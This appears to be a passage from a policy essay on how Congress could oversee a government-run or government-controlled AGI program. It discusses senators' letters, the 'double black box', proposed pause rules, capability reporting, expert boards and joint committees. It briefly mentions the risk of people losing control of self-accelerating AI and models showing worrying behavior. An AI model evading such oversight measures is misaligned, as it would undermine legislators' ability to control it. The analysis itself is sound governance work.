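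The dispute prompted six senators to write to other AI companies on March 25, in letters that Senator Warner's office (2026) released. They asked which models each company had given the Pentagon and whether anyone had tested them for lethal use without human oversight. They also asked whether the contracts stopped companies from telling Congress about unlawful uses, and how engineers with security clearances could warn bosses who lacked them. These are good questions, but the fact that senators on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees were asking the suppliers suggests that oversight of the Pentagon had not given them the answers. If the government had owned Anthropic, the head of the laboratory might have made the same objection privately and lost the job without Congress hearing why.

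Legislators outside those committees depend even more on the press. In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to the White House asking for a closed briefing on its use of AI (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They had read that Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Maduro. They also blamed AI for an American strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school, though the cause of that strike is disputed, and for an operation in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified.

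A bill from Banks and Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report serious security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours and worrying model behavior within seven days. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. The reports and certifications would go to the Pentagon, so Congress would still have to ask for them.

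### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret agencies harder to oversee in a new way. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about her book of the same name, describes the outer box as the secrecy that has always surrounded national security. The inner box is the AI system, which reaches its conclusions in ways people cannot fully follow.

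A committee with complete access to a program can learn that a model identified a building as a military target, but it may be unable to find out why. The officials who make the decisions may not know either, according to the Social Science Research Council's description of Deeks's book. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks also warns that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with other aims might correct. She expects the country to keep relying on its usual "surrogates" for the public, especially the congressional committees. Public attention can still make a difference. A review of the book in Lawfare mentions two cases in which agencies changed their plans for AI after outsiders objected.

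The inner box may be less of an obstacle than the metaphor suggests. Investigators can question a model a thousand times about the same photograph, changing one detail each time, which they cannot do with a human analyst. The model can also leave an exact record of what people asked and what it answered. A committee would need the original model and those records, and agencies might not keep them. Raskin and Garcia asked the White House what it does with its chatbot records. The National Archives lets agencies judge when their use of AI has created a record they must preserve.

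Deciding what to measure is harder. An overseer of the A-12 could in principle compare the plane's weight with the weight specified in the contract. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure how far AI has begun to speed up its own development, or how likely people are to lose control of it. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI or what risks it might pose. The managers of a state program could therefore honestly tell a committee that a model was safe and be wrong, and a second expert might not be able to settle the matter. Public ownership would not solve this problem, and might make it worse if secrecy kept out the university and company researchers who are trying to invent better tests.

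### Designs for overseeing a state program

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed design. (AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking.) The paper takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. It proposes seven features, including rules for pausing development, an internal audit team and a formal way for technical staff to dissent.

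Two of the features directly concern oversight. First, technical teams would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. This would fill a gap in the special access laws, which require notice mainly when a program starts. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time for warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Second, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block decisions such as training a new model.

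These reports would go to the board, selected executive branch officials and the project's own audit and risk teams, but not to Congress. Congress could easily add its committees to the recipients by law. Protecting the board would be harder, because a president who disliked its decisions might dismiss its members, as Trump did with the Democrats on the privacy board in 2025.

Other proposals would strengthen Congress itself. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a joint House and Senate committee to address the danger of automated AI research. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, has promised a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). Senator Ben Ray Luján had already asked for a select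 committee in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper wants one too, with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (letter from his office, 2026).

Their sponsors mainly have private companies in mind, but Congress could put a state program under the same committee. The committee's power would depend largely on details the sponsors have not settled. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was strong because the law entitled it to information and every atomic energy bill went through it. Hickenlooper's committee would "complement" the existing committees, which suggests that those committees would keep their bills and budgets. He also writes that his committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. This is an ordinary appeal to party colleagues, but if Republicans regarded the committee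 as a campaign tool, it would find it harder to get secrets from a Republican president.

Existing law offers two more models. One is the law on covert action. In 2023 Deeks suggested regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI in much the same way, so that the president would have to approve them and notify Congress. The other is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at nuclear weapons plants. Its experts can see classified documents, and it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

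| Design | Access | Understanding | Power | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board within the project | Strong for the board, nothing guaranteed for Congress | Strong | Strong, unless the president can replace its members | Weak |
| Joint or select committee on AI | Strong only with a legal right to information | Depends on its staff | Strong only with control of bills or money | Members face voters, who may not know what they did |
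| Approval modeled on covert action | Good for the uses the law covers, none for training | Little help | Weak, since Congress gets notice but no veto | Weak, though the president has to sign |
| Safety board modeled on nuclear plants | Strong | Strong on safety | Weak, since it only gives advice | Best of the four, since voters can read the advice |

The expert board and the public safety board would complement each other, because the expert board could stop a training run and the public safety board could tell the public why a run should have been stopped. Congress would have to act much faster than it has so far. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

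### Partial control and an open program

Of the ways the state could take control of an AI developer, classified nationalization would let most legislators see the least of the work. Under Senator Sanders's plan, the government would own half of each company. The directors it appointed would see board papers that no official can demand today. If the shares still traded, the company would have to keep publishing audited accounts, and its staff could leave and criticize it. But government directors would normally have to keep the company's secrets, and the government, as half owner, would lose money whenever it delayed a product.

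The state could also require information from developers without owning them. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would make developers give a federal testing program their code, training data and weights on request. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could approve it. This would keep an important choice with legislators, but the threshold could go out of date while they debated it, because developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computing. Congress would also see only what the energy department passed on.

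One advantage of full ownership is that the government is clearly responsible for the developer's decisions. With partial control, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. When OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model in June, after talks with the administration, outsiders could not tell whether the company had chosen to or officials had insisted. A legislator who thought the decision was wrong would not have known whom to blame.

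An openly run program would do best on all four tests. NASA, the US space agency, is a fair model. Congress debates its budget in public, and the Government Accountability Office reports every year on the cost and delays of its largest projects. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, an independent board published its findings within seven months. A public AI laboratory could publish its budget, test results and accidents while keeping its model weights and hacking methods secret. Any member of Congress could then question its managers and ask outside scientists whether the answers made sense.

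Such a program would be hard to keep open to scrutiny, especially if the government had created it out of fear of China. CAISI published its evaluations voluntarily, and officials reportedly ended the practice with an instruction. Congress could make that harder by requiring publication in the law that created the laboratory, with a deadline for each report and an automatic funding cut if the laboratory missed it.
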